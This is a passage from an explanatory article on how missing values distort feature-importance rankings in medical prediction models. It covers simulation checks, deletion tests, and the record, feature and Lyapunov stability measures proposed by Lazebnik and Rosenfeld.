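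The observed-data ranking should change when testing habits change. If the hospital stopped testing patients over 60, the protein test would be useless to a model, and a ranking that still put protein first would be wrong. Losing the same number of values at random would reduce the test's usefulness much less. *AICO* recommends considering observed-data importance when developers expect the pattern of gaps to persist after deployment, so this measure is a poor guide once that pattern changes.

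Under MNAR, the correct answer also depends on whether the model can use the gaps. Suppose the protein is high in 60% of 200 cancer patients and 10% of 800 others, a difference of 0.50, and a faulty device leaves half of the high values blank. Among the recorded values, the shares fall to 43% and 5%, so the difference is only 0.38. A method that skips gaps would rank the protein below a feature with a difference of 0.45, although the protein's full-data importance hasn't changed.

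A model that accepts gaps would lose nothing here, because a blank always means a high value. Its ranking should stay the same until the hospital repairs the device or the blanks start to have other causes. But if the device was already faulty during baseline data collection, a method that skips gaps starts with the wrong ranking and can keep it through every later deletion.

### Checking whether a ranking is correct

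The most direct check is to simulate data in which the true order is known. Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 records with 20 independent features, whose weights in the outcome were proportional to 1, 2, 3, ..., 20. They then made the model worse by removing records and by removing features.

| What remained | AUC | Importance scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 records, all features | 0.68 | Highly variable, with no clear order |
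| All records, 10 features | 0.62 | Clearly separated |

The less accurate model had the more trustworthy ranking. Across six real medical datasets, removing features preserved the ranking better on three and removing records did so on the other three, with one significant result each way. These datasets had no known true order, so the study measured agreement with the ranking from the full dataset. Removing features usually did better relative to removing records after the researchers had dropped strongly correlated features.

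They explain the synthetic result by counting the records that help a model tell two features apart. These are records in which the difference between the two features decides the class, and the model needs examples in both directions. With $d$ decisive records, the chance of having both kinds is

$$1 - 2\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^d + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d$$

The chance is 13% with two decisive records and 89% with ten. A record needs both values to show which feature matters more, so deleting values has a similar effect to removing records. Deleting 30% of each column leaves both values in 49% of records. If that reduces ten decisive records to five, the chance drops from 89% to 56%.

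A second check is to start from a complete real table, delete some values and compare the resulting importance scores with the complete-data scores. This reveals errors that stability scores don't measure, because the average squared error of an importance score is its variance plus the square of its bias. If troponin's true importance is 9, a method that always returns 5 has no variance but an average squared error of 16. A method that averages 9 with a standard deviation of 2 has an average squared error of only 4.

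The complete-data scores are the right reference only for full-data importance. For observed-data importance, the reference should come from a large table with the same kind of gaps.

When no complete table exists, it still helps to compare rankings under two ways of handling the missing values. *ITU-DESC*, a paper on a dementia score, points out that filling gaps with random draws removes any information in the pattern of who took which measurement. The features that ranked highest under both treatments therefore probably don't rank highly because of that pattern.

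A third check is to test the ranking, and not just the model, by predictive performance. The analyst can retrain a model on only the top ten features from each ranking and compare the losses on new records. An alphabetical ranking would usually fail this test. The new records should be complete if the question is about full data, and have the usual gaps if it is about the hospital's current practice. If features are correlated, the test may not show which ranking is better, because two different sets of ten can predict equally well.

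The original model's accuracy is a weaker guide. In Vo and colleagues' experiments, a lower prediction error sometimes came with a higher Shapley error. Lee and colleagues suggest finding out why accuracy is low by training on smaller and smaller samples. If small cuts hardly change the AUC but large ones lower it sharply, the model probably lacks useful features rather than records, and its ranking may still be valid.

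### Changing records and features together

Lazebnik and Rosenfeld (2024), in *A new definition for feature selection stability analysis*, argue that existing stability measures miss problems such as unevenly distributed gaps. Most of these measures compare the features that a method selects from different sets of records. But a hospital may also stop using a test or change how it defines a diagnosis, which changes the columns. They therefore distinguish three kinds of stability:

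- **Record stability** compares selections after a change in the rows.
- **Feature stability** compares selections after a change in the columns available.
- **Lyapunov stability** allows both changes at once.

If $a(D, F)$ is the set of features that a method selects from records $D$ and available features $F$, and $\gamma$ is a similarity measure such as the Jaccard index, then

$$S_L = \gamma\big(a(D_1, F_1),\, a(D_2, F_2)\big)$$

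The name comes from the study of moving systems, where an equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if a system that starts close enough to it stays close. The new definition has no such guarantee, because it doesn't relate the size of the change in the selection to the size of the change in the data. Lazebnik and Rosenfeld say the concept is only inspired by the original.

The researchers calculated all three scores on 90 real datasets with eight selection methods. Record and feature stability differed significantly for all eight methods, record and Lyapunov stability for seven, and feature and Lyapunov stability for six. The results show that the scores measure different things, but not that any of them is better. They also provide little evidence about missing data, because most datasets had no missing values and the researchers removed any missing values for seven of the eight methods.

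They examined gaps separately in 1,000 synthetic datasets, where each row and column had between 2% and 10% of its values missing.

| Kind of stability | Average score with missing values |
|---|---|
| Record | 0.407 |
| Feature | 0.882 |
| Lyapunov | 0.392 |

This experiment spread the gaps evenly, so it doesn't test the claim about uneven gaps. The Lyapunov score didn't differ significantly from the older record score. Without results for the same datasets before deletion, we can't tell how much the gaps lowered any of the scores.

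Lazebnik and Rosenfeld prefer feature stability for missing data because it gives the highest score and changes least as values go missing. Their choice has the same problem as the alphabetical ranking, since a score that hardly changes can't be used as a warning about missing values. Low record stability may even have been correct in this experiment, because the description of the data mentions no outcome that depends on the features. Without such an outcome, a method that looks for predictive features has none to find.

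Their argument about columns still helps in designing a deletion test. An experimenter can delete 60% of the values for one expensive test and 5% of the values in every other column, or remove a column entirely, and then compare the rankings with the usual measures. Before deleting anything, the experimenter should use the complete data to work out how far the ranking ought to move.
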